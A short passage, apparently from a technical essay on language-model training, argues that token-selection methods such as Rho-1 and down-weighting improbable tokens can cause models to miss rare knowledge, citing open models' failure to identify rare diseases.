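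Fine-tuning can also aim to teach something unfamiliar, such as the letter puzzles that models learned with the ordinary log loss but not when improbable tokens were given less weight. For facts, methods such as Rho-1, which select tokens during further pretraining, carry the greatest risk of losing something useful. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the patient's relevant features. If the curated text contains little about these diseases, Rho-1 may skip tokens from which the model could have learned about them.
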